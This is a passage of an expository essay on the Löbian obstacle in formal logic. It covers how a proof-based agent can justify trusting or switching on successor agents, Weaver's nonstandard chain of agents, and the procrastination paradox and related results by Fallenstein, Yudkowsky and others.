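| R or RM3 with → | proves everything if combined with necessitation | holds for Prov | holds if □ meets the three conditions for → | unprovable in R# |
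| Łukasiewicz logic, new □ read as truth | every instance, but ω-inconsistent | holds | fails | half true, and neither provable nor refutable |
| Łukasiewicz logic, Prov | not every instance | holds | holds | unprovable, as in PA |

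## Whether accepting the schema lets an agent delegate

So far the assistant M′ has only searched for proofs, and M has decided what to do with them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper was mainly about a harder case, in which an agent also hands over the decisions. As Weaver explains, M only has to accept one judgement from M′, that a particular action is permitted. An agent that hands over control has to accept in advance every such judgement its successor might make. The same problem arises when an agent rewrites its own program, since the rewritten agent is in effect a successor.

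The agent can't get around this by working out beforehand what the successor will do. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, because anyone who could predict them could have played as well as it did. But they knew it chose moves in order to win. An agent that builds a more capable successor has to rely on similar general knowledge of how the successor chooses its actions.

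### The approval criterion

Let M₁ be an agent that reasons in a system S and has a goal G. Number its possible actions, and let Act₁(n) mean "M₁ performs action n". M₁ performs action n only if S proves

Act₁(n) → G

Suppose action c switches on a successor M₂, which also reasons in S and uses the same criterion. M₁ knows how M₂ works, so S proves the following.

1. Act₂(n) → Prov(⌜Act₂(n) → G⌝), for every n (M₂'s criterion)
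2. Act₁(c) → ∃n Act₂(n) (M₂ will do something)
3. Act₁(c) → ∃n (Act₂(n) ∧ Prov(⌜Act₂(n) → G⌝)) (from 1 and 2)

So if M₁ switches M₂ on, M₂ will take some action that provably leads to G. To conclude that G will actually happen, M₁ needs

Prov(⌜Act₂(n) → G⌝) → (Act₂(n) → G)

Because n is a variable, this is uniform reflection. The plain schema is enough if M₁ has a finite list of M₂'s possible actions, since M₁ can then check them one at a time. But by Löb's theorem, M₁ generally has neither form of reflection, so it can't approve even an exact copy of itself.

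An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. In the progression PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, each system after PA adds uniform reflection for the one before it. An agent that reasons in PA₅ can approve one that reasons in PA₄, which can approve one that reasons in PA₃, and so on. The sixth agent reasons in PA and can't approve another that reasons in PA, so the chain ends there.

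Line 2 is also an assumption, because M₂ might never find an action that meets its criterion. Weaver suggests that M₁ could know line 2 if there is a brute-force way of achieving G and M₂ only has to look for a faster one. Another option is to redefine G so that finding nothing after an exhaustive search is an acceptable outcome.

Weaver mentions that letting the second agent think but not act easily avoids the whole problem, since M₂ is then another M′. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some parts of its program.

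### Weaver's chain of agents

In Weaver's system S□, every theorem is provably assertible, so M₁ can replace Prov in line 3 with □. Capture and distribution then give

Act₁(c) → □G

The box rule doesn't make this good enough. It would let M₁ act on □(Act₁(c) → G), but that doesn't in general follow from Act₁(c) → □G. Weaver therefore puts boxes into the criterion. If both agents may act on Act(n) → □G, though, the same argument gives M₁ only Act₁(c) → □□G, which has one box too many. Each agent's criterion has to allow one more box than its successor's, so with ordinary numbers the number of boxes allowed drops by one at each successor, as before.

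To keep the countdown from ending, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on to the base system, with the axiom

κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1

for each i. Write □[k]G for G with k boxes in front. Since □ is a predicate that applies to code numbers, k can be a variable or one of these constants. With an operator, someone would have to write out the boxes. The criterion for agent Mᵢ is now that the system proves Actᵢ(n) → □[κᵢ]G, and M₁ can approve M₂ as follows.

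1. Act₂(n) → Prov(⌜Act₂(n) → □[κ₂]G⌝), for every n (M₂'s criterion)
2. Act₁(c) → ∃n Act₂(n) (M₂ will do something)
3. Act₁(c) → ∃n (Act₂(n) ∧ □(Act₂(n) → □[κ₂]G)) (from 1 and 2, because every theorem is assertible)
4. Act₁(c) → □□[κ₂]G (from 3, by capture and distribution)
5. Act₁(c) → □[κ₁]G (from 4, because κ₁ = κ₂ + 1)

Line 5 is what M₁'s criterion requires. M₂ can approve M₃ in the same way, and so on indefinitely. All the agents reason in the same system and differ only in their criteria.

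Weaver calls the system nonstandard because the constants can't all be natural numbers. Each is one less than the one before, and no sequence of natural numbers goes down forever. The axioms are still consistent with the base system, because a proof uses only finitely many of them, and one can satisfy any finite number of them by making κ₁ large enough. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He regards the criteria along the chain as effectively equivalent because the constants have no definite values, even though the criteria appear to get stricter.

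However, Weaver's two main theorems can't both hold for the enlarged system, although he assumes without proof that they do. The first makes every theorem assertible, and the second rules out proofs that arithmetical falsehoods are assertible.

1. For every n, the system proves κ₁ > n, by using enough of the axioms about the constants. It can also prove this general fact about itself.
2. ∀n □(κ₁ > n) (from 1, because every theorem is assertible)
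3. □∀n (κ₁ > n) (from 2, by the axiom for "for all")
4. □(κ₁ > κ₁) (from 3, because κ₁ is one of the numbers that n ranges over)
5. □⊥ (from 4)

Since ⊥ implies every sentence, G is assertible with any number of boxes in front, and every action meets M₁'s criterion. Dropping the assumption that all the axioms about the constants are assertible would block line 2. But M₂'s proof that it may switch on M₃ uses one of those axioms, so M₁ would lose its general reason to accept M₂'s proofs.

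Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper presents two ways to construct an endless chain in which each agent can justify switching on the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. In the first, each agent has its own theory, which proves that the next agent's theory is sound. The second, Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", uses the fact that parent and child search for proofs at different times. Weaver thinks both constructions are clever but have a nonstandard flavour, and that this is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem. A theorem supports his view for chains of theories like the first.

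### The procrastination paradox

Suppose the goal is that someone eventually presses a button. One agent is in charge each day, and it can press the button or leave the decision to the next day's agent, which works the same way. An agent presses the button only if it can't prove that leaving the decision to the next agent achieves the goal.

The first agent knows that the second will act only on a proof that its action leads to someone pressing the button, and it trusts such proofs. It therefore concludes that someone will press the button if it leaves the matter to the second agent. The second agent reasons in the same way about the third, and so on. Every agent leaves the button alone, and each has a proof that a later agent will press it. Assuming that a successor will do something doesn't prevent this, because leaving the matter to someone else counts as doing something, so Weaver's chain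 allows this outcome too.

The argument also works for theories. Suppose T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on all extend PA, and each proves the reflection schema for the next. Let Later(n) mean that some agent after agent n presses the button, and let agent n press exactly when Tₙ₊₁ does not prove Later(n). The definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma allows it. The following argument can then be carried out in Tₙ.

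1. If Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n), then Later(n) is true. (reflection)
2. If Tₙ₊₁ does not prove Later(n), agent n presses. (definition)
3. Agent n or a later agent presses. (from 1 and 2)

For n above 0, line 3 is Later(n−1), so T₁ proves Later(0), T₂ proves Later(1), and so on. By the definition, no agent presses, yet each of these theories proves that some agent does.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, credits Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong with the general theorem that if each theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. In such a model an agent does press the button, but its number is larger than every ordinary natural number.

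A commenter on Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* pointed out that the proof needs the series to be definable in arithmetic, and Fallenstein agreed. The argument above needs this too, since Later(n) refers to Tₙ₊₁ for a variable n. Any series an agent can compute is definable in arithmetic.

The theories can still be consistent, although T₀ is ω-inconsistent, like the union of reflection stages in Halbach's example. T₀ proves that some agent presses, but for each particular n it can verify that Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n), so it also proves that agent n doesn't press. An agent can therefore trust its successors and remain consistent without ever achieving its goal.

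Another objection in the same discussion was that such a series is useless because its theories could always be combined into one. Fallenstein replied that T₀ already contains all the others. If Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then Tₙ proves that it does, so by reflection Tₙ also proves φ. But T₀ still isn't suitable for every agent, because an agent that reasons in T₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁ but not one that reasons in T₀, so mathematical strength can only decrease along the chain.

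### How much the infinite case matters

The discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributes the error to a missing base case. Each agent correctly reduces its own success to that of the next agent, but the reductions never reach an agent that presses the button. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent gives its successors a countdown that must end, some agent presses it. The chain from PA₅ down to PA has such a countdown, which is also why the chain can't go on indefinitely.

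One participant doubted that the paradox shows a real problem, since agents seem unlikely to keep passing a task on forever and many decision procedures fail when there is no last moment. The reply was that people immediately see, even in the infinite case, that an agent who wants the button pressed has to press it now, so a formal system that misses this fails to capture how people reason. It may also help to require that events in the far future make little difference to how well an agent does, because the agent would then lose something by waiting, though it isn't obvious that every goal works like this. The participants asked whether a civilisation that lasts for a very long time and then dies could be almost as good as one that lasts forever.

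Neither argument settles much about ordinary deadlines, but the theorem matters even for a finite task. A theory that wrongly proves that someone presses the button may also wrongly prove that a program will finish, and a deadline for pressing the button doesn't correct the second error.

### Which systems are open to it

An agent can procrastinate in this way only if its system proves something false. This can't happen in a system whose theorems are all true, such as Epistemic Arithmetic, Alexander's system with local axioms or the arithmetic built on T-BAT's principles. But none of these three lets M₁ approve an endless chain of successors. Epistemic Arithmetic has no general way to infer □φ from a successor's formal proof of φ. In the other two, □ doesn't cover proofs that use reflection, so M₁ can't accept M₂'s reasons for approving M₃. The Logic of Proofs doesn't help either, because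 M₁ has to approve M₂ before M₂ has found any proof that M₁ could name.

Christiano's probabilistic reflection principle is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a simpler version of the failure, using an oracle that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Let Lₙ be the statement that agent n or a later agent presses the button. Agent n must press if Lₙ₊₁ has a probability below 1; otherwise, it may do anything. If Lₙ had a probability below 1, so would Lₙ₊₁, and agent n would have to press, making Lₙ certain. So every Lₙ has probability 1. No agent is therefore required to press, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if nobody ever does.

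Łukasiewicz logic with a truth predicate has a similar weakness, because it proves that some number has a property, but assuming that any particular number has it leads to a contradiction.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a formal model in which simple designs either let an agent put off an important task forever or prevent it from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself. They argue that this dilemma extends beyond the model. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a similar trade-off, in which the strongest forms of self-trust lead to inconsistency and weaker ones lead to procrastination.

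MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists a workshop note by Fallenstein on an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. Consistency is enough for goals such as "no agent ever issues a forbidden command". Suppose M₂ proves that an action meets this goal, takes the action, and some agent later issues a forbidden command. PA could verify both events by calculation, so M₂'s theory would be inconsistent. M₁ can prove that M₂'s theory is consistent, so it can approve M₂. The argument doesn't work for the button, because no finite calculation verifies that nobody will ever press it.

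Demski and colleagues move away from proofs. They note that Armstrong had shown how probabilistic reasoning avoids the Löbian obstacle, but not that agents that reason this way would preserve their properties in their successors. They sketch basic results about this preservation for agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of an action's outcomes.

### Leaving the belief in soundness unstated

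One could object that M₁ never needed reflection as an axiom. Anyone who reasons in S and acts on the results already believes that S is sound, since otherwise the results would be no guide to the world. This belief is about how the formulas of S relate to the world, and by Tarski's theorem S can't express that relation for its own language, so on this view the belief belongs outside S. It applies to every proof in S, whoever finds it, so M₁ can rely on a successor's proofs for the same reason it relies on its own. Löb's theorem shows only that S can't prove its own soundness, and this needn't stop M₁ from believing that S is sound.

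But this doesn't specify a different agent. If the belief plays no part in M₁'s reasoning, M₁ still can't derive Act₁(c) → G, and its criterion still forbids switching on M₂. If the belief does play a part, M₁ is reasoning in a stronger system S′, which is S plus the assumption that S is sound. As with PA₁ and PA, M₁ can then approve successors that reason in S, but not ones that, like M₁ itself, reason in S′.

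A successor's beliefs don't matter if it only supplies valid proofs in S, as M′ does, or if its every action rests on such a proof. It could even hold inconsistent beliefs, or none. But M₂ may also have to decide whether to switch on M₃. If M₂ does so because it believes that S is sound, its reasoning uses an assumption that S doesn't contain, and M₁'s belief that S is sound doesn't justify trusting that reasoning.
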